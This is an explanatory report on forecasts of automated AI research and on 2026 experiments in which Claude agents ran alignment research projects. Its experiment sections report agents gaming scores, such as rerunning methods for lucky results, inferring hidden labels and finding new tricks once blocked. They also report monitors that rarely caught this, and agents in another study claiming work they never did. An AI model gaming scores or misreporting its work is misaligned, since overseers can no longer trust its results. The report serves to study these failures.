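The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons all concerned coding. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and the forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

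By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted a better guide than time horizons, so their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added AI company revenue and coding uplift. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The excess over 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

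The three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, though Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift settings. Kokotajlo's final median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three assumed that nobody deliberately slows development.

The August revision was also the first to draw on a direct test of taste. In early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on problems whose answers the testers could verify. After these results, Lifland raised the advantage of a top researcher from 3.7 to 4 and the rate at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. The AI Futures Project reports that, in the same revision, Halstead pointed out that the team did not use taste to forecast the automated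 coder. Halstead took the results as a reason to expect human-level coding sooner as well.

Until then, progress had looked slower than in AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February and raised that to about 75% in July. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration, five months earlier than in AI 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration from AI by November.

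All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They got July or September 2027 by extrapolating the recent growth in research taste linearly, depending on how they handled uncertainty, and mid-2028 by extrapolating the uplift reported by staff at AI companies. They also kept only the runs of the original model that reproduced the 1.7-fold acceleration, and these had a median of February 2027. In a typical run of this kind, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, though this is inferred from the model rather than measured. The forecasters looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

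Others reacted more cautiously. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought agreed that full automation looked closer but was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, noted that progress had sped up without faster growth in training compute. This counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling at several times today's pace.

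### METR's model without research taste

Thomas Kwa of METR found the AI Futures Model too complicated and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. Changing one parameter could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026, Kwa responded with METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, whose model has 8 parameters instead of 33.

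It has no separate variable for taste. Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already requires, and leaves out the superhuman taste that might come later. A single fraction *a* stands for the automated share of all AI research work. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, which limit the speed of the whole:

growth rate of *S* = (*L* / (1 − *a*))ᵐ *C*ⁿ / *S*ᵈ

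Here *L* is human labour and *C* is computing power, both of which Kwa specifies in advance. Kwa guesses that *m*, the exponent on labour, is 12% to 35% of *m* + *n*, which lies between 0.8 and 1. If *m* is 0.225 and computing power and software stay the same, raising automation from 50% to 99% multiplies the labour term inside the brackets by 50 but research output by only 2.4.

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa's range for the speed of automation implies that effective compute must grow between a thousandfold and 240-million-fold to take automation from 50% to 99%. At the model's starting rates, software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, which multiplies effective compute by 13 each year. Automation would then reach 99% between 2.7 and 7.5 years after January 2026 if it was at 50% that month, the top of Kwa's range for its starting level.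 The full simulation also accounts for the acceleration from automation and the slower growth of computing power after 2029, and its median date is around 2032.

Kwa chose conservative assumptions, including that automation never quite reaches 100%, and wrote the note in about 15 hours. The exact year deserves little weight, and it looks late given the November evidence. The exercise does show that forecasters can predict rapid automation of AI research without assuming that coding is automated before research taste. They need a separate taste variable mainly to estimate how much faster research becomes once AI does the coding.

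### Whether the order is a finding

The AI Futures Model sets part of this order by definition. A superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder, so it can't arrive first. If AI matched the research taste of the best human researchers while still failing at some coding tasks, the model would record both milestones on the day AI mastered those tasks. The simulation can therefore produce a short gap between the milestones, but not a result in which taste comes first.

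The length of the gap depends largely on how good an automated coder's research taste is and how quickly it improves, and in December 2025 the forecasters had no direct measurements of either. Kokotajlo checked his results against his intuitions. With his settings, when AI speeds up coding tenfold, it also reaches the taste of a median researcher at an AI company, which he thought sounded about right. But he had chosen the settings partly by intuition, so the check was not independent.

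An outsider who sees only faster overall progress can't tell either whether it came from coding alone or from coding and research taste together. With the worked example's twentyfold ceiling, a 1.7-fold rise in research effort requires about 22 times as much coding labour if taste hasn't changed. If AI with median taste has also taken over the decisions of the weaker half of the staff, 11 times as much is enough. Davidson likewise leaves open whether better coding or something else caused the speed-up at Anthropic.

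There is still little direct evidence on research taste. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it, found little earlier work on how much improved taste would speed up AI research. Epoch AI makes a similar point about research automation in general, which forecasters have mostly had to track through proxies such as computing power. The limited evidence from 2026 suggests a smaller lag than the three-stage picture implies. P-Zero's result for Opus 5 came before anyone had an automated coder, and so did Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts on seven verifiable problems.

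Both results concern taste that testers can score, as we would expect from the argument from checkability. The forecasters define taste to include both choosing a problem and selecting the next experiment. AI might master one long before the other, and a single number for both wouldn't show the difference.

### From capabilities research to alignment

The models depend on a measurable result, software efficiency (*S*), which rises when researchers need less computing power to reach the same capability. Taste is the value that a well-chosen experiment adds to *S*. Griffin pointed out that alignment research has no equally direct measure that is safe to use. A researcher who is good at lowering a model's score for lying may therefore still have poor taste in what to measure.

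Taste is hard to measure in a field without a final measure of success. Anthropic had to use human opinion as the ground truth for TASTE, its benchmark of judgement about AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers often disagree, so the benchmark concentrates on cases where they agree. A model could therefore do well by learning the field's consensus, including its mistakes. *TastyBench* avoids expert judges by ranking papers by how fast they accumulate citations, but in a field like this, citations may mostly track what researchers find interesting.

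However, an automated coder might speed up experimental alignment work more than the AI research that produced it, because alignment experiments often need less computing power. If computing power had an illustrative weight of 0.2 instead of 0.63 in the formula above, a hundredfold increase in coding labour would speed up experiments 5.9-fold instead of 2.1-fold. Lifland makes a related adjustment to the forecasts because the AI Futures Model leaves out the possibility that AI companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips.

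Conceptual work needs hardly any code, so the first stage of these models, automated coding, would do almost nothing for it directly. Such work needs good judgement about questions and arguments, which the models include only as far as it makes experiments more valuable. If that judgement improves along with the research taste that testers can score, conceptual work could speed up quickly. If it doesn't, an AI company could reach the milestone of a superhuman AI researcher and still have nobody, human or AI, who could reliably judge whether its alignment plan was sound.

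Experience may not supply the missing judgement in time. Researchers plausibly acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and their taste goes out of date as research moves into new territory. A capabilities project can keep its taste current by running more experiments, but someone reasoning about systems much more capable than any that exist has no such results to learn from.

Poor alignment could also slow the coding stage. Halstead thinks it plausible that AI systems' reasoning and alignment, rather than their technical skill, will determine when an automated coder arrives. A company can't dismiss its programmers if it has to check whether the agents did what they reported. Halstead says these problems have already reduced uplift, so the trend partly accounts for them, but they could slow the trend further if reliability improves more slowly than skill.

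## Experiments in which AI agents do alignment research

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic twice gave AI agents a whole alignment project. The agents proposed training methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. Anthropic calls such an agent an automated alignment researcher. Both projects were outcome-gradable, meaning a program could score each attempt without human judgement. The experiments therefore tested automation where it should succeed first according to the argument from checkability.

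### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may eventually have to train AI systems on tasks that the systems understand better than their trainers do. The trainers' feedback will then contain mistakes, and a system that learns only to copy the feedback will copy the mistakes too. Nobody can study this directly without a superhuman system, so in 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a substitute called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels examples in place of the human trainers, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The stronger model can end up more accurate than the weak one because it already has a lot of relevant knowledge from its earlier training.

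The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and *c* is its accuracy after training on correct labels instead. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 65% with the teacher's labels and 80% with correct ones, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Researchers need the correct labels to calculate the PGR, so they can use it only on questions whose answers they already know.

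Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested automation on this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

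They then started nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated workspace but could share findings on a forum and copy the other agents' code. The team removed the correct labels from the workspaces. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the method's PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

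The comparison with the two researchers makes the agents look better than they should. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and these two were tuning known methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data had in effect become tuning data, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new examples. Still, the agents went from a poor result to a nearly perfect one without anyone telling them which experiments to run.

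Most of their methods were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.75, treated a label as more trustworthy if the teacher had given the same label to examples that the strong model internally represents in a similar way. It combined this with a few related signals and trained the student only on the most promising half of the examples. Wen and colleagues found this idea rather alien, but they could understand it. Understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than coming up with the methods would have.

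### Vague directions and detailed plans

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. For comparison, they ran a second team of nine agents without directions. This team improved more slowly and finished with a lower PGR, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it was still almost three times the human baseline. The agents without directions quickly converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself.

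More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. During development, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas for the agents to follow. Many sounded principled but didn't work, and the agents wasted computing power on them when they would otherwise have changed direction after the first bad results. Requiring a fixed sequence of steps also hurt performance. Agents that could plan their own work tended to test an uncertain assumption using little compute before starting a full training run, while agents following the fixed sequence went straight to the full run. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because Wen and colleagues didn't repeat them at full scale.

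### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

To test whether the agents' methods depended on something peculiar to the chat data, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to two new tasks, judging whether mathematics answers were correct and whether code was correct. They retuned the settings but didn't change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It depended heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

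The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, combines that estimate with the strong model's initial prediction to get a corrected label, trains on the corrected labels, and repeats. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The strong model's initial predictions about which reply was better were too uncertain to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they could have gotten clearer predictions, since they tried only one simple way of asking. Anthropic described this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better.

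The agents also raised their scores in ways that didn't solve the problem. Some found patterns in the mathematics and coding data that revealed the answers without help from the teacher. Others repeated a run many times and kept the luckiest result, or used the server's replies to work out some of the hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the team tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

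Wen and colleagues disqualified the entries they caught, and they used the chat data for the main experiment because it was the hardest to exploit. They had also included test problems from a different source than the training problems, which is a common safeguard, but some of the tricks worked on those too. PGR is about as easy to run and as objective as a check on alignment research can be, yet people still had to look at how the agents got their scores before they knew which ones to believe.

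### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which describes their experiment on ten known faults. They later removed "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to well-characterized failures. Their design greatly reduced the reward for tricks that work on only one dataset.

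For each fault, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to improve an open model with between two and seven billion parameters. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each team member then chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its account to fit them. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Each accepted method got about half an hour of training on one chip. A separate program scored the resulting model and posted the score on a leaderboard that the whole team could see. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

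For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then combined the fractions from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is low if any one of them is low, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score well. For example, a method that closes 50%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 29%. A method that closes 60% on two and nothing on the third scores zero.

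Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the original model on all ten. They also ran behavioural audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and holds conversations designed to bring out the fault, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation. The models did better than before in almost every audit. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, so they were not just tricks for particular datasets.

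However, this depended on which benchmarks the agents could see. In a separate run, the agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model wrongly obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on one related benchmark that they had not seen, and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). Three teams that each optimised one jailbreaking benchmark also achieved almost no average improvement on the others.

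The audits also cast doubt on the highest scores. On Petri's scale, where 10 is worst, the original model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, while the winning method lowered it only to 5.7. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winning method lowered it to 2.1. The agents' progress from the middle of the leaderboard to the top may therefore have added little real safety. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two faults.

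All ten winning methods also lowered the models' scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the general capability check because it used only 200 test items and could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring method got 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started to refuse too many harmless requests. They had expected this shortcut and written a rule against it. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6, so without the rule the agents would have more than doubled their score by making the model less useful.

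In August the monitors rarely caught the agents cheating. Another monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods afterwards and found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. This monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but later models may hide such plans better. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives another reason for caution. On HackBench, a test it introduces, current research agents could not adequately locate reward hacks, which are ways of raising a score without doing the task.

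Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a far more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best set contained about 2,400 examples. This improves on April's production-scale result, perhaps because the agent searched for a method directly on the large model instead of importing one from a small model. But the agent was optimising the audit score itself, so the 65% has no independent check like the hidden benchmarks in the main experiment.

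### Agents and human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to write 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends on whether one compares averages or best results. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

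The human researchers were also at a severe disadvantage because they never saw a result. Chen and colleagues implemented each human idea as written and scored it, while the agents could revise their methods after every score. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The score was a geometric mean, so an idea that failed to improve just one benchmark scored zero even if it improved the others. A researcher who saw this happen might have been able to fix the problem in an afternoon.

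The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The real methods weren't equally good, so this effect inflates the agents' lead but doesn't account for all of it. Chen and colleagues give both caveats and don't present the result as a direct comparison. They take it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

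The agents' cost advantage is clearer. Chen and colleagues report that model use cost $4 an hour per agent, so five agents could work for the full 48 hours for $960, not counting the chips. They paid researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took one researcher eight hours would cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the agents would do better if they started from a human idea. They ran 30 teams that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 that chose their own direction. Teams given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before changing it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups reached similar scores.

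The agents still drew on human ideas. All the teams had read the same survey of research by people, and most of their methods refined published ones. On sycophancy, for instance, 98% of the methods used a single known technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The experiment tested only whether it helps to have a person choose the starting point.

For deception, the agents and the best human researcher arrived at nearly the same idea, which was to train the model to answer a question under pressure as it would without pressure. The researcher concentrated the training on cases where the model gave in. The agents added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. If the agents could get this far from the literature alone,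 that would help explain why the researcher's proposal helped them little.

### Why directions helped in April but human ideas did not in August

The researchers gave the agents different kinds of help in the two experiments, so the results do not necessarily conflict. In April, nine vague directions spread the agents over nine areas. In the main August comparison, all five agents on a team started from the same detailed proposal, which did nothing to spread them out. That proposal was more like the specific ideas that had made the agents perform worse in April's development runs.

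Chen and colleagues tried to get the agents to use more varied methods in a smaller experiment on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests phrased to get past a model's refusals. They compared teams given no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams in which each of the five agents started from a different one, with seven runs of each. They measured the variety of methods in bits. A team would score 3 bits if it used all eight known families of method equally often, and 0 if it used only one.

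The teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits and those with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly what a team would score if 92% of its methods came from one family and 8% from another. Their final results were also about the same. The agents could see which methods were leading and were allowed to drop their starting ideas, so they converged. April's directions may have lasted longer because an agent could change its method many times and still follow a direction as broad as "reweight the data".

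Variety may also have been less valuable in August, because researchers had already published workable methods for these faults and every team began by reading about them. The agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, and teams that explored more widely did not finish with higher scores. April's agents also had some earlier methods to start from, but none came close to solving the problem, so they had more to gain from trying unusual approaches.

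Alternatively, the benefit in April may partly have been luck, because Wen and colleagues ran only one team with directions and one without. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their own system to test the effect, repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than the effects they were trying to measure. Separating these explanations would require giving vague directions to several of August's teams and comparing them with several teams that had none. Neither paper reports such a test.

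The August result covers only ideas for methods. People had already chosen the fault, the benchmarks and the rules about what an agent may sacrifice to improve its score, so the result does not show that agents no longer need human guidance.

### Research questions without a score

No group outside Anthropic seems to have published a replication of either study, although Anthropic released the code for both. Other groups have tested agents on research that has no automatic score, and the agents did much worse.

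The most comparable experiment is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which used the same model as the August study, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers took the central questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one, and asked at least one author of each paper to review the result as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for.

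The agents surveyed the literature, fixed technical problems and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers first tried, but dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

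The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later pointed out. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use the models' judgements for training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right about both.

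Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, but more capable models have come out since. Still, the contrast with August is informative because the model was the same. Opus 4.8 could improve a training method over 150 attempts when each one received a score, but it couldn't reliably tell when an experiment was too weak to answer an open question. Both kinds of project are experimental, so the main difficulty here was the lack of a score.

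*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) found a similar problem in the natural sciences and scientific machine learning. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up research, along with the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Welleck found integrity failures in 114 of them, most often claims about work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misconduct of this kind in their two projects, so how often it happens probably depends on the agent and the task.

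### Judgements that come before the score

Before any agent started work at Anthropic, people had decided that a small model teaching a larger one is a useful proxy for people supervising a superhuman system. They had also decided which behaviours count as deception, and that a model shouldn't get credit for refusing harmless requests. Bowkis and colleagues therefore place the April experiment in an early stage of automation, where agents optimise a measure while people set the targets and judge what the results imply about real systems.

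Designing such measures is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups this design work with conceptual research, because he can easily imagine AI automating the rest of experimental research without automating that part. Agents have made some progress at designing measures, but *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that when people and agents create benchmarks together, people still play a crucial role, especially in generating ideas. If Cotton-Barratt's grouping is right, Anthropic's experiments show agents doing most of the work that counts as experimental, once someone has supplied a good measure.

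Researchers can't use the same design to measure how good agents are at conceptual work. Suppose they asked nine agents to improve Hubinger's argument that a model might behave well in training to protect a goal its developers never intended. The agents would need a score to raise, such as an approval rating from expert readers or another AI model, and what happened in April suggests that they would find unpredicted ways to raise it. Wen and colleagues could recognise a trick when they found one, because they knew what an honest solution would involve and could see in the code that a method had bypassed the teacher. A reader has no comparable way to find out that a persuasive argument is unsound.

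For the same reason, the experiments provide no evidence that agents are bad at conceptual work. An agent might already write better arguments about alignment than most researchers, and neither study would have detected it. To compare uplift in the two kinds of work, researchers would have to give the same agents both kinds of task and measure them against people with equal time and feedback. Expert reviewers like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study could judge the conceptual tasks without a score. But the reviewers would have reached their own answers by argument alone, and if they were wrong, they might mark down an agent that was right.

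## Measurements of how much AI speeds up each stage of research

In most AI research, people still work alongside the agents, so the overall speedup depends on how much faster AI makes each stage of a project and what share of the project's time that stage used to take. AI companies and outside researchers have measured several stages separately, and since September 2026 they have also published measurements for whole companies.

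### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent on implementation, and AI makes implementation ten times faster. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if implementation took no time at all, the other 50 days would remain, so the project could never go more than twice as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (*a*/*g* + (1 − *a*)/*h*)

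where *a* is the share of time that implementation took, *g* is how many times faster it has become, and *h* is the same figure for everything else. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into a textbook case of it when its model Claude began writing code faster than people could review it.

In the 55-day project, the other stages now take up 91% of the time. Making them just 25% faster would bring the project down to 45 days, which is better than instantaneous coding could achieve alone. The same tool also has very different effects on different kinds of research. The shares of time below are invented:

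| Project | Implementation 10 times faster | Implementation instantaneous | Implementation 10 times faster, the rest 1.5 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental, 70% implementation | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Experimental, 50% implementation | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Conceptual, 5% implementation | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.6 |

Faster coding barely helps the conceptual project, but a modest improvement in thinking, reading and writing helps all three.

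The formula assumes that the project stays the same. But a researcher who can produce code with little effort might run ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The ceiling on the speedup would then no longer hold, although the extra experiments may be less useful than the first.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

The best-known comparison of human and AI research ideas used models that are now long out of date, but it revealed a lasting problem with judging ideas on paper. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University had 49 experts in language processing and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write research ideas on the same seven topics. The team put all the ideas into a uniform style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which were human. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.6 for novelty and the human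 ideas 4.8. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on a topic were distinct.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher.

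Reading the proposals was therefore a weak check, and its errors favoured the AI. Today's models may well have better ideas. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues' agents beat the best human proposals on seven alignment faults, although the agents could revise their methods after every score. But the 2025 result still matters for conceptual work. Researchers can't spend 100 hours testing in practice an argument about systems that don't exist yet, so they have to rely on the kind of first reading that misled the reviewers in 2024.

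### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of how well Claude models choose what to try next during a research project. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, Anthropic picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models were shown only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

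Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than they do. Suppose researchers choose well 90% of the time and a model 64% of the time, independently of each other. The model would win 64% of comparisons drawn only from the researchers' mistakes, despite being much worse overall. Anthropic makes the same point and presents the test as a way to compare models. Even that comparison depends on a Claude judge, which might be biased towards the way other Claude models reason.

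The test also covers only the choice of the next step within an investigation. Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals.

### Writing and running code

AI has improved most clearly at implementation. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

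The 52-fold speedup is in how fast the training code runs, not in the research as a whole. A team with faster code still has to decide what to train, and most experiments don't start with that much waste to remove. The result mainly shows how good Claude has become at a task with a clear score, as we would expect from the argument from checkability.

Claude's share of Anthropic's code also rose, from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

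When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else. Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Claude's success rate on the coding tasks that Anthropic rates as most open-ended also rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, though here too the judge was another Claude.

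As coding gets faster, more of the remaining work is reading what AI agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and a measure of coding speed would miss this new kind of work.

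### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines the division of labour in a much wider group. It covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them as planning (what to do, which approach to take or what would count as finished) or execution (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

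This looks like the predicted order, with AI taking over implementation before framing. But the study recorded only who made each decision, so it doesn't show who could have made it well. A user who tells Claude which approach to take may be better than Claude at choosing one, or may just know what they want. The sample also includes lawyers and managers, not only researchers, and it leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation, which presumably make more of their own plans.

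Claude makes about 30% of planning decisions. In sessions where it made over 80% of them, each prompt led to about 16 actions, compared with about 8 when the user controlled execution. The study doesn't measure how much time either arrangement saved.

### From more code to more research

In July 2026, Kwa estimated how much more research Anthropic would get done if its researchers wrote 8 times as much code. In the simplest version of the estimate, research output is proportional to the amount of code multiplied by the amount of everything else researchers do, with each raised to the power of its share of their time. If coding took half their time and nothing else got faster, research output would increase by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

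That is higher than the ceiling of 2 in the bottleneck formula, because Kwa lets extra code partly substitute for other work. Kwa argues that the code figures rule out a strict bottleneck. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, instantaneous coding would double researchers' time for the other half of their work, so they could use only twice as much code. They wouldn't write 8 times as much unless at least some of the extra was useful.

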